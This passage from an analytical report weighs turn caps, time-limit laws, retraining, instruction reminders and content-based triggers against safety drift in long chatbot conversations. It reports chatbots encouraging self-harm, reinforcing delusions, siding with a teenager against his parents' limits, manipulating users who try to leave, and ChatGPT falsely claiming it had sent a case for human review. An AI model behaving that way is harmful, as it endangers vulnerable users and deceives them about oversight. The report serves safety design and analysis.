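OpenAI also had the summaries rated in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note about suicidal intent could carry over into a user's unrelated sessions until it expires. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

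The single-conversation results weigh against using caps alone. They suggest that a model can learn to recognize danger from the early part of a long conversation, which a cap discards. The multi-conversation results suggest that a developer could clear the context but keep the warning signs in a safety summary. This would delete the chatbot's earlier concessions while retaining the fact that the user is at risk. It seems clearly better than a plain reset, although OpenAI measured responses to dangerous requests, not whether a reset with a summary reduces drift.

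### Limits on time

Lawmakers have mostly regulated time rather than turns, and until recently they required only notices.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | All users of AI companions | A notice at the start and every three hours that the user is not talking to a human | In force since November 5, 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Users known to be minors | A reminder every three hours to take a break | In force since January 1, 2026; Adam's Law repeals this part |
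| California, Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Children under 18 | Default limits of one hour of continuous use and two hours a day | Signed September 10, 2026; most duties begin July 1, 2027 |
| China, draft rules on human-like AI | Users of chatbots that interact emotionally | A break reminder after two hours | Draft from December 2025; final rules in force since July 15, 2026 |

New York's rule is the weakest of these as a limit on use. The statute, as given in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human, and doesn't mention a break. An announcement reproduced in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State* nevertheless lists the notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use". The rule's advantage is that it applies to all users, as Morrison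 Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* points out, while California's reminder covers only known minors.

China's current requirements are less certain. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, describe the two-hour reminder in the draft rules. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) covers the final rules but doesn't mention the reminder. It does list a broader ban on inducing emotional dependency or addiction and on undermining users' relationships with other people.

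Adam's Law requires more than a reminder. By default, chatbots must limit children to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). *A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate release from the legislators who wrote the bill, specifies that only a parent can change these defaults. The law covers "companion chatbots", but Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children.

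The law addresses two weaknesses of Bing's cap. The daily total stops a child from opening one session after another on the same chatbot, but each operator can count only the time on its own product, so a child could still spend two hours on each of several. The law also requires persistent memory to be off by default, which makes each new session closer to a true reset.

But turning memory off could also remove warning signs. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June version of the bill, defines persistent memory as any use of information or analysis from earlier conversations in later ones. Read literally, that would include OpenAI's safety summaries. Unless the enacted law words this differently or makes an exception, the children the law is most meant to protect could lose that safeguard by default. The law does require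 a crisis protocol, under which an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

An hour also leaves plenty of time for drift. At one turn a minute, it allows 60 turns, twice Bing's last known cap. In Salmani and Lewis's tests, most of the loss of safety had happened by the sixth reply, which a user could reach in a few minutes. These time limits make more sense as protection for children's sleep, schoolwork and friendships than as a control on the model's behavior.

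They also don't apply to adults. The few participants in Moore's study who gave their ages were all at least 30.

### Evidence that time limits work

No published study appears to show that any of these rules changed how much people use chatbots or how often they come to harm. Singer and Sheehan noted in February 2026 that neither California's approach nor China's had been tested at scale. New York's notice requirement has been in force for about a year, long enough for a company to compare usage before and after, but no company seems to have published that comparison.

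Adam's Law may not produce much public evidence either. It requires independent child-safety audits, but the bill digest published by CalMatters (2026) indicates that the state attorney general can request the reports only for cause, and that any reports submitted are confidential. The June version of the bill would have let qualified researchers study anonymized audit data. If the final law dropped that provision, outsiders will have to rely on what companies choose to release.

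Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters, announced in 2025 that it would end open-ended roleplay for under-18s, as Moore and colleagues mention. This is closer to a ban than a cap. It could have shown whether teenagers then used chatbots less or only moved to a competitor, but nobody can tell without data from several companies.

One lawsuit suggests that a limit can backfire when the chatbot undermines it. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier bill describes the case of a 17-year-old in Texas who had become attached to a chatbot and withdrawn from his family. His parents tried to limit his use, and when he told the chatbot, it allegedly replied that it was sometimes not surprised to read about children killing their parents after years of abuse. A limit built into the software would have been harder to evade than his parents' limit, but he could still have complained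 about it in the next session. A chatbot that sides with the user against the limit may do more harm than the extra hour of use would have.

### The cost to long work

Premise 5 is that the harm avoided outweighs the use lost. Someone who is debugging a program or drafting a report has to explain the task again after every reset, and each extra turn is another chance for the assistant to fail. If explanation takes the first two turns of each session, a 10-turn cap leaves eight for new work, so the user needs about 25% more turns to finish. The cap then reduces the total number of failures only if the average failure rate per turn falls by more than 20%. With a 5-turn cap, the rate has to fall by more than 40%.

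A good summary would reduce the work of starting over, but it would also bring back some of what the reset removed. The users who lose the most from a reset have the strongest reason to undo it. A programmer with a half-finished project, for example, will probably paste in as much of the old conversation as the product accepts. This may be harmless in coding and writing, because the models in Lu's experiments drifted only slightly there. But if so, the cap wasn't preventing much harm in those tasks, and the user's extra work had almost no benefit.

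### The cost to people in distress

A fixed cap on turns can also end a conversation at a dangerous moment, such as immediately after the user mentions suicide, because it applies regardless of what the user has just written. The user would then have to start again with a chatbot that has no record of what they said.

Some users may experience a reset as a death. Fear that the company would erase "their" chatbot was a consistent theme in the logs that Moore and colleagues read, and it seemed to feed delusions about AI developers. One user, who believed that a company had killed his AI girlfriend, talked about killing people there. The study doesn't report what led him to believe this, but a product that regularly wipes the conversation would give such a user new evidence for it.

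The alternative is to let the conversation continue. OpenAI describes responding to high-risk conversations by calming the situation, refusing dangerous details and guiding the user toward other help, all of which require further conversation. Moore's team offers some clinical support for continuing, citing research that talking about suicidal thoughts can benefit patients, but adds that this has to be done sensitively and that chatbots may struggle to do so.

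Whether continuing the conversation is better than ending it depends on how well the chatbot responds. When users in Moore's logs expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. If ending the conversation would have done neither good nor harm, continuing was better only if an encouraging reply does less than about six times as much harm as a discouraging reply does good. That condition is hard to meet if a single encouraging reply can contribute to a death.

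These percentages come from a small group of people who were harmed, mostly while using GPT-4o, so they probably make continuing look worse than it would be for a typical user or with a current model. Ending a conversation abruptly can also cause harm. The calculation is mainly useful for showing what the disagreement depends on. The case for cutting people off gets weaker as models get better at these conversations.

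A third possibility is to bring in a person. China's draft rules would have required a human to take over when a user clearly raised self-harm. Singer and Sheehan call this logistically complicated. They also cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's concern that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse.

The strongest reply to OpenAI's approach is that a chatbot that never has to stop is a risk in itself. Friends go to bed and therapy sessions end, but a chatbot can keep agreeing with someone at four in the morning, when they are exhausted and nobody else is awake to disagree. Moore's team suggests that extreme chatbot use may accompany social isolation, which can make delusional experiences more serious. It also cites research in which companion apps used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave. In those cases, a limit that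 the chatbot can't argue with would help users leave.

This is a good argument for a daily limit but a weaker one for a session cap, because the user could keep starting new sessions until morning. With a daily limit, the product could also warn the user well in advance and let a crisis conversation finish before the limit applied.

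## Other ways to limit drift

A developer has little reason to use a turn cap if it can reduce drift as much by retraining the model, repeating the model's instructions during the conversation, or stepping in only when a conversation starts to go wrong. Some evidence supports each of these measures, but much of it comes from small studies or from developers themselves, and none of it compares the measure directly with a cap.

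### Retraining

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) reports that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. OpenAI says this is because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later it might give an answer that breaks the company's rules.

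By October, OpenAI had retrained GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) puts the reliability of its latest models in long conversations at over 95%. OpenAI based the test conversations on real-world scenarios and picked ones likely to go wrong. When users asked for suicide or self-harm instructions, the updated model was safer, and its safety held up better as the conversation went on.

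If the failure rate stays level, a cap would prevent no drift in these conversations. But OpenAI's text doesn't give the number or length of the conversations, or define "reliability". A 95% rate is good if it is the share of whole conversations with no unsafe reply. If it is the share of individual replies that were safe, and failures were independent, 79% of 30-turn conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply.

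The 95% figure also needs a comparison with short conversations. The closest one is in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), where the same model scored 89% on a separate set of difficult requests for self-harm instructions, up from 80.5% for the August version. The two tests use different material, so the higher score doesn't show that long conversations are safer. To measure the effect of length, a developer would have to put the same request to the model early and late in a conversation, and the addendum has no results by length.

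OpenAI's choice of test cases may exaggerate the improvement. It built several of its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older model was bound to score poorly. On difficult mental-health conversations, automated grading scored the August model at 27% and the October model at 92%, so undesired responses fell by almost 90%. Clinicians who compared the October model with the older GPT-4o found only 39% fewer undesired responses. OpenAI had reported that even the August model was better than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies, so the October model's gain over GPT-4o should have been larger than its gain over the August model. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time, so their ratings are imperfect too.

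Georgetown Law (2025) criticized OpenAI for not describing its methods in detail and not committing to regular updates. In May 2026, OpenAI reported gains in long conversations but didn't give the starting rates, so the results don't show how the failure rate changes with length. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* mentions new tests that simulate extended mental-health conversations. These could show how the rate changes if the company published the results turn by turn.

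Outside researchers have also found improvement. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o in the consumer product, but the updated models still showed substantial levels of bad behavior. Results differed greatly between the consumer product and the API. According to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an MIT lab that had earlier worked with OpenAI on a study of heavy users found the new model much better in conversations that mimicked mental-health crises.

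Some newer models may become safer as a conversation gets longer, so a cap could make them less safe. 404 Media reports that in the test by Nicholls and colleagues, the models with better safety scores became more cautious the longer the simulated delusional conversation went on.

Retraining therefore looks like the best long-term answer, as the hierarchy of controls would suggest. It doesn't inconvenience users, and it can change how the failure rate varies with conversation length. But it takes months, it may not help with failures the developer didn't think to train against, and the developer has to recheck the result for every new model.

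### Reminding the model of its instructions

A developer can also repeat the model's instructions partway through a conversation. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Drift No More?* and proposed a mathematical model in which drift levels off instead of growing without limit.

They measured drift as the difference between a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, that reads the same conversation. At each step, both models assign a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence summarizes how far apart those probabilities are:

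D = Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y)),

where q(y) is the test model's probability for token y, p(y) is the reference model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the two models agree exactly, D is 0. If the test model gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10% while the reference gives them 50% each, D is about 0.37.

In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and in 100 to 200 words. The user's later messages conflicted with these rules, for instance by asking for a personal anecdote. The conversations lasted eight turns, with reminders of the rules at turns 3 and 6. In the other task, the models played customers who were shopping or booking flights, with reminders of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7.

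Dongre and colleagues describe the change from one turn to the next as

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t).

Here g is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a reminder. To estimate the tendency, they fitted a straight line to the changes:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t) + noise.

The expected change in divergence is zero at the fixed point, D* = −a/b. If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above D* and rise when it is below. For LLaMA-3.1-8B without reminders, a was 29.2 and b was −1.432, so D* was 20.4. At a divergence of 15, the line predicts a rise of 7.7 by the next turn, and at 25 it predicts a fall of 6.6.

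Reminders lowered the fixed point to 17.6 for this model and from 1.8 to 0.6 for GPT-4.1, but the fixed point rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger LLaMA-3.1-70B. The results were more consistent in the customer task, where reminders reduced the average divergence of all three models tested by 6 to 12%. A judge model also rated the replies given with reminders about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale.

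The fixed points are less reliable than they appear. In the fitted equation, any distance from the fixed point D* is multiplied by 1 + b at each turn. Without reminders, that factor is −0.43 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, so the divergence alternates above and below 20.4 by shrinking amounts and settles there. With reminders, b is −2.444 and the factor is −1.44, so the swings would grow and the divergence would never settle at 17.6. The real conversations probably didn't show these growing swings. Eight turns give only seven changes, and the reported correlations are all values that seven points can produce, so each line was probably fitted to seven points.

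A negative slope is also weak evidence of a force that pulls the model back. If the divergence varied at random around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow a high one anyway, and the slope would be about −1. Both slopes for LLaMA-3.1-70B are close to −1. They still suggest that drift did not accumulate over eight turns, but a test of that length could easily miss a slow rise over 50 turns.

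The choice of reference also matters. A model can differ from GPT-4.1 in style while giving safe answers, and GPT-4.1 can drift too, so divergence from it is not the same as misbehavior. In one place, Dongre and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's divergence from itself is below 0.05, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed point of 1.8. They acknowledge that another reference could change the estimates and that they did not test safety-critical conversations.

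### What to say in a reminder, and when

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment in which drift did not level off. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The researchers ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages (14 turns) each. After every four messages, four judge models rated how strongly the student showed each of 18 symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54.

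Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and was still falling at the end. The researchers suggest that drift in Dongre's conversations may have leveled off because a customer's task keeps returning the conversation to the goal, while the friend in their scenario never mentioned the student's assigned character.

They tried three kinds of message to the model, and compared the rate of decline after the point where the messages could first have an effect:

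- A fixed two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed the decline by 22 to 27%.
- Repeating the whole description of the character slowed it by 35 to 38%.
- A new instruction, written by a separate monitor model that had seen which symptoms were fading or exaggerated, slowed it by 87%.

The 87% figure probably overstates the benefit of specific corrections. The monitor worked from the same 18 items that the judges scored, so its corrections may have improved the model's scores more than its adherence to the character. The study also didn't test specific corrections on a fixed schedule, so it can't separate the effect of the wording from the effects of the timing and the monitor's extra information.

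For the first two kinds of message, the researchers compared a fixed schedule of three interventions with a trigger that fired when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting level. The trigger did no better on average, probably in part because it cannot act until drift has happened. It also used more interventions, typically four or five per conversation. A higher threshold would reduce that number but let the model drift further before each intervention.

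Each reminder helped only briefly. The model saw the message only while writing its next reply, and then the software removed it. On the fixed schedule, the score changed by less than a point across intervals with a reminder and fell by about 5 points across intervals without one, though part of that difference comes from the steep decline before the first reminder. A developer would probably have to keep repeating the instructions throughout the conversation.

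These results may not carry over to an ordinary assistant. The model was losing an unusual character the researchers had assigned to it, whereas a cap is meant to keep an assistant in its usual one. The researchers left out the default persona because earlier work had found that it drifted negligibly, at least in this kind of everyday chat.

A pilot presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 studied failures closer to those that worry developers. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran 27 conversations of 12 turns each with nine simulated users. Each user had one conversation with periodic grounding prompts, one with a single safety instruction that gave the model a persona, and one with neither. Judge models scored how far the assistant confirmed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from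 −1 to 4. Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73).

However, periodic grounding did only 0.03 points better than the single instruction, so repeating the prompts may have been unnecessary over 12 turns. With nine simulated users, the pilot could not rule out a difference of 0.2 points in favor of grounding. The judges did not see the prompts, but they may have recognized the condition from the assistant's style, since a simple classifier did so 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% by chance.

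Reminders add little to the model's input. In Jain's study of student conversations, 30 turns came to about 11,500 tokens, so repeating a 200-token instruction at that point would add less than 2%. Reminders also don't interrupt users or make them lose work. But unlike a reset, a reminder leaves the assistant's earlier concessions in the context. None of these three studies compared reminders with a reset. Until someone does, reminders look like a sensible default to try before a cap, though they haven't been shown to replace one.

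### Prompting the user to stop or start again

Since August 2025, ChatGPT has reminded people to take breaks. Gizmodo's *After a Deluge of Mental Health Concerns, ChatGPT Will Now Nudge Users* quotes OpenAI's promise of "gentle reminders during long sessions", whose timing the company would keep adjusting. According to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's safety researchers had proposed the idea several months earlier, after a joint study with MIT of heavy users, but some employees considered the study too small and poorly designed to act on. The company took up the suggestion only after reports of severe harm to some users.

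A break doesn't change the context, so it can help with the user's tiredness or lost sleep but not with the model's drift. There seems to be no published evidence on how many people take the break, as with the reminders that some laws now require.

Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, has proposed nudging users to start new chats instead of capping conversation length. This would clear the context, as a cap does, but users could refuse. Adler came to the subject through the case of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced over nearly a month in 2025 that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate depended on him. Adler (2025) analyzed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

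A nudge makes the most sense when the user would lose little by starting a new chat, for example when the subject changes. A programmer halfway through a task can dismiss it, which avoids the main drawback of a cap, but so can the people at greatest risk. Suppose the failure rate is 0.1% times the turn number, as in the earlier example, and a fifth of users start a new chat every 10 turns when the product suggests it. Over 100 turns, the average number of failures per user would fall from 5.05 to 4.15, compared with 0.55 under a hard cap. The real benefit could be even smaller, because someone who believes the chatbot has awakened in this particular conversation is unlikely to leave it voluntarily.

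Brooks's case also shows why the chatbot shouldn't explain what the product does. When he asked to report the conversation to OpenAI, ChatGPT told him it had marked the case for human review, which it couldn't do. A nudge should therefore come from the product's interface, in fixed wording, rather than from a model that may already be drifting.

### Acting on content instead of length

A content-based trigger is software that checks a conversation for signs of trouble, such as suicidal statements or an assistant's agreement with a delusion, and acts when it finds them. ChatGPT already has several. OpenAI blocks replies that its classifiers flag as unsafe, sends conversations about harming other people to human reviewers, and reroutes some sensitive conversations to safer models. Its planned trusted-contact feature would let adult users name someone to notify when the user may need support.

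A trigger can also lead to a smaller repair. The product could rewrite one bad reply, as in Weilnhammer's experiment, or keep the model's activations within a set range, as in Lu's experiment.

A trigger can act at turn 2, when many of the failures in controlled tests began, without interrupting a 200-turn coding session, but it only works if it detects the problem. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its classifier had let through some replies it should have blocked, usually because it rated them as less serious than they were. The same system can also make errors in both directions. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* describes a study in which crisis alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios but failed to appear in certain higher-risk ones.

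As with the judge models used in testing, most alarms will be false because dangerous messages are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a trigger catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. In a million messages, it would catch 450 of the 500 but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so 22 of every 23 alarms would be false. A stricter setting might wrongly flag only 0.1%, or about 1,000 messages, but if it caught only 70% of the real cases, it would miss 150 of them instead of 50.

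How sensitive the trigger should be depends on what happens after an alarm. If the product only switches to a more careful model, 22 false alarms for each real one may be acceptable in exchange for missing very few real cases. If it ends the conversation or contacts a relative, that many false alarms would be intolerable. A sensible design would use a sensitive trigger for mild responses and require much stronger evidence for drastic ones.

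Detecting drift also doesn't help unless someone acts on it. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The conversation continued for weeks, whether or not OpenAI was running those tools on it at the time.

### When a crude cap is the better backstop

The main advantage of a length cap over a content-based trigger is that a cap doesn't have to detect a problem. It applies even when nobody anticipated the type of failure, when a user disguises a request, or when a delusion builds so gradually that no single message looks alarming. A trigger is likely to miss these cases, and some of them are more common in long conversations.

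The more failures the trigger catches, the harder it is to justify adding a cap. Suppose that 100 conversations continue past turn 100, and that 20 of them would go seriously wrong after that point. A cap at turn 100 would interrupt all 100 to prevent 20 failures, or five interruptions per failure prevented. If the trigger already catches 16 of the 20, a cap on the rest would interrupt 84 conversations to prevent four failures, or 21 per failure. If the trigger catches 19, the cap would interrupt 81 conversations to prevent one failure. These figures assume that resets work perfectly and that the trigger raises no false alarms.

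By the same calculation, a cap can be worth having just after a model's release, when the developer may not yet know how many failures its triggers miss. The cap limits the damage while the developer finds out. It has to come late enough to spare most ordinary work, and the failures it is meant to stop have to become more frequent as conversations get longer. The developer should also lift the cap in a crisis, and a safety summary could carry any warning signs into the next session. Even then, a cap comes too late for failures that start in the first few turns.

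### The measures compared

| Measure | What it acts on | Evidence | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model's behavior at every turn | OpenAI reports over 95% reliability in hard long conversations, without a curve by turn; outside tests also find newer models better | Months of work and new tests for each model; none to users | Misses failures the developer didn't train against |
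| Reminders to the model | The instructions in the context | Leins and colleagues found 22–38% slower loss of a character; Dongre and colleagues had mixed results; Liu and colleagues found less confirmation of false beliefs | A few hundred tokens each time | Wears off quickly and leaves earlier concessions in place |
| Specific corrections by a monitor | The particular behavior that has changed | 87% slower loss of a character in one exploratory comparison | A second model that checks the conversation | May improve the measured score more than the behavior |
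| Break reminder | The user's time and tiredness | No published measure of its effect found | A brief interruption | Users ignore it, or return to the same context |
| Nudge to a new chat | The context, if the user agrees | Adler's proposal, apparently untested | Some lost context | The most attached users refuse |
| Content-based trigger | Signs of trouble in the messages | In use at OpenAI; studies and the company itself report misses | False alarms, and monitoring of private conversations | Misses gradual, disguised or unfamiliar failures |
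| Turn cap | The length of the context | No published comparison of sessions with and without one | Interrupts good conversations as well as bad ones | Comes too late for early failures; users can start again or paste the old text back |
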